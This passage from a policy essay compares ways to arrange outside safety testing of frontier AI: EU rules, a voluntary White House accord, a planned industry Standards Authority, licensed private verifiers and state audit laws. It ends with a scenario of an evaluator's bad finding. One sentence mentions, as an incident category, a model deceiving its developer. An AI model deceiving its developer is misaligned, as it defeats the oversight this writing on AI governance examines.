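Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Illinois sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, so the EU rules should cover more models.

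The Act lets developers test their own models, but companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to bring in qualified outside evaluators. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Companies could use the second exception often, because there are few evaluators and many of them specialise.

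Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta said in July 2025 that it would. A company that does not sign is still subject to the Act and has to show in some other way that it manages the risks properly. The Commission can still send experts to test its models.

### The White House accord

The US government has preferred promises to laws. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has testing agreements with the British and American governments, did not sign.

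Mascellino lists four layers of control that the accord asks for:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they found.

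This structure is sensible, and large banks use something similar. It gives outside testers a direct route to the board, which few of them have had. But the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

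The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an outside auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give METR three months and access to internal records. Another might hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to look at a few of them. Desai is right that the accord leaves this open, though she runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who can do the work.

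On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, without saying who would be on it or what it could do (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, the FTC is probably the nearest thing to an enforcer, because it can act against companies that deceive their customers, and advertising an independent audit that never took place might well count as deception.

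### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that could decide who qualifies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it in July 2026 as a US-led organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He also wanted it to be able to slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Industry would provide most of its funding, because testing on that scale needs a lot of computing and expensive staff.

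FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Its authority comes from the law, which generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and an expelled broker usually has to stop trading.

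An AI version with similar backing looked possible for a while. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering one. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree. They did not agree, and a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, partly because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved.

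So the companies went ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. By early December, they had not announced a launch.

Li (2026), in a Chinese-language summary for Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the plan. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. Some thought CAISSI lacked the resources and wanted the authority to run additional tests, but nobody had worked out how the two would divide the work.

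Certifying auditors would fill the gap that Desai describes, but it would also give companies a say in who may audit them. The working group's list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR. If she took the role, she would advise a body that decides whether her own organisation is qualified. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list, so she may not become an adviser.

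The larger weakness is that an AI company could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling its models, whereas a broker that quits FINRA usually loses its business. The planners had not said what the authority would do to a member that broke its rules. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight, so they may see this problem too.

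Rivals worry instead that the authority will be too powerful. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Gomez competes with all three. But if large customers insisted on the authority's approval, the three founders would have a lot of influence over what smaller competitors had to do. The planners expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of evaluations, but might include them later if their models became capable enough.

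In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA supports this argument, since the law and a federal agency supply most of its authority.

Adding that oversight would bring its own legal difficulties. American courts are wary of letting private bodies use government power without close supervision. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier on whether an AI version of FINRA would survive such challenges. A purely voluntary body mostly avoids this problem because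 it has no government power.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a different way to combine private testers with public authority. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they suggest that governments should decide what results they want and let private companies compete to achieve them:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.
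2. Private regulators apply for a licence and show that their methods can achieve that outcome.
3. The law makes every developer above a certain size hire one of the licensed regulators, though the developer can choose which.
4. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods.
5. The government checks the regulators' results and takes away the licence of any that fail.

Private regulation should appeal to people who want many testers, because no single office decides how to test a model. It should also work faster than ordinary regulation, since a private regulator can change its methods without waiting for new legislation. The government still needs enough expertise to tell a good regulator from a bad one, but that takes fewer people than testing every model itself.

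The main criticism is that developers will shop around for the most lenient regulator, as issuers of mortgage bonds did with credit rating agencies before 2008. Shopping around can work even if every regulator is honest. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 80% chance of rejecting a dangerous model. A developer that has to accept the first verdict has a 20% chance of approval. If it can try all five and show the public only a pass, its chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

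A register of every engagement, including those a developer abandons, would expose most shopping between regulators. So would requiring each new regulator to read the previous one's report before taking on a model. Assigning regulators by lottery, as Gujarat did with pollution auditors, would prevent shopping, but it would also remove most of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on.

The government would also struggle to check results because the worst outcomes are rare. Bad food inspection will eventually leave many customers sick, but a bad AI regulator could approve dangerous models for ten years without a catastrophe, and officials would have little evidence that it was worse than its rivals. They would have to judge its tests instead, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building tests that reliably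 measure what they are supposed to is still very difficult.

Some states have begun preparing for third-party audits. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private organisations certify models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits, a strong incentive to take part. The version that became law only asks a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for what it calls independent verification organisations, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and gave evidence in support of some of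 them.

California will have a register of auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor, while Illinois will require them to hire one but has no register. A developer could sensibly use a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit, though neither law requires it to.

The FRONTIER bill, still a proposal in Congress, would use licensed private verifiers at the national level. A national system would at least spare companies from dealing with several sets of state rules.

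### What happens to a bad finding

Suppose that in spring 2028 a private evaluator is testing an unreleased closed model under contract. The evaluator finds that the model can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a dangerous virus, and that the safeguards often fail to prevent this. The developer plans to launch in ten days and does not want to delay the launch.

| Step | Voluntary system | Illinois audit law | EU rules |
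|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging the test | The developer, if it wants to | The developer must hire an auditor once a year, but not for this test | The developer, if it signed the code. Otherwise the Commission can order one |
| Passing on the finding | The evaluator tells the developer | The developer must summarise its risk assessments by launch day | The developer must report to the Commission's AI Office |
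| Telling the public | Nobody has to | The developer must publish the summary, and later the redacted audit | The developer publishes a summary if that helps to reduce the risk |
| Fixing the problem | The developer's board, if it signed the accord | The developer must follow its own framework | The developer first. The Commission can then demand changes |
| Delaying or punishing | Nobody outside the company | The attorney general can sue for a fine | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model and impose fines |

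In the voluntary system, the developer's managers and board decide whether to act on a test result. The evaluator can urge them to delay release. If they refuse, it could go public, but it would probably break its contract and lose access to the next model. It could also warn CAISSI, if its confidentiality agreement allows that, and CAISSI could warn the White House. Officials might then do nothing, or they might pressure the company or use export controls, as they did with Claude Fable 5.

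Illinois's rules would improve the public's chances of finding out, because the developer couldn't lawfully publish a summary that misrepresented the risk. But the finding would not count as a "critical safety incident", because nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived its developer, so the 72-hour deadline would not apply. If the company's framework ruled out releasing such a model, the auditor should discover the breach at the next annual audit. By then the model might have been on sale for most of a year, and the attorney general could seek a fine equal to less than half an hour of the company's revenue.

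If the framework was vague about such models, the auditor might have no breach to report, even though the evaluator's finding was in the company's files.

In Europe, the developer's report to the AI Office should include the evaluator's work, and the Commission would have the staff to read it and the power to respond. It could ask for more documents, send its own experts to repeat the test, and then demand better safeguards or tell the company to withdraw the model. This would take time, because the report may not arrive until launch day and officials would need to gather evidence that could survive a challenge in court. The developer could also launch the model outside Europe while it argued with officials.

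A late order would still be useful against a closed model, because the developer can switch off access in an afternoon. It would be much less useful against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.
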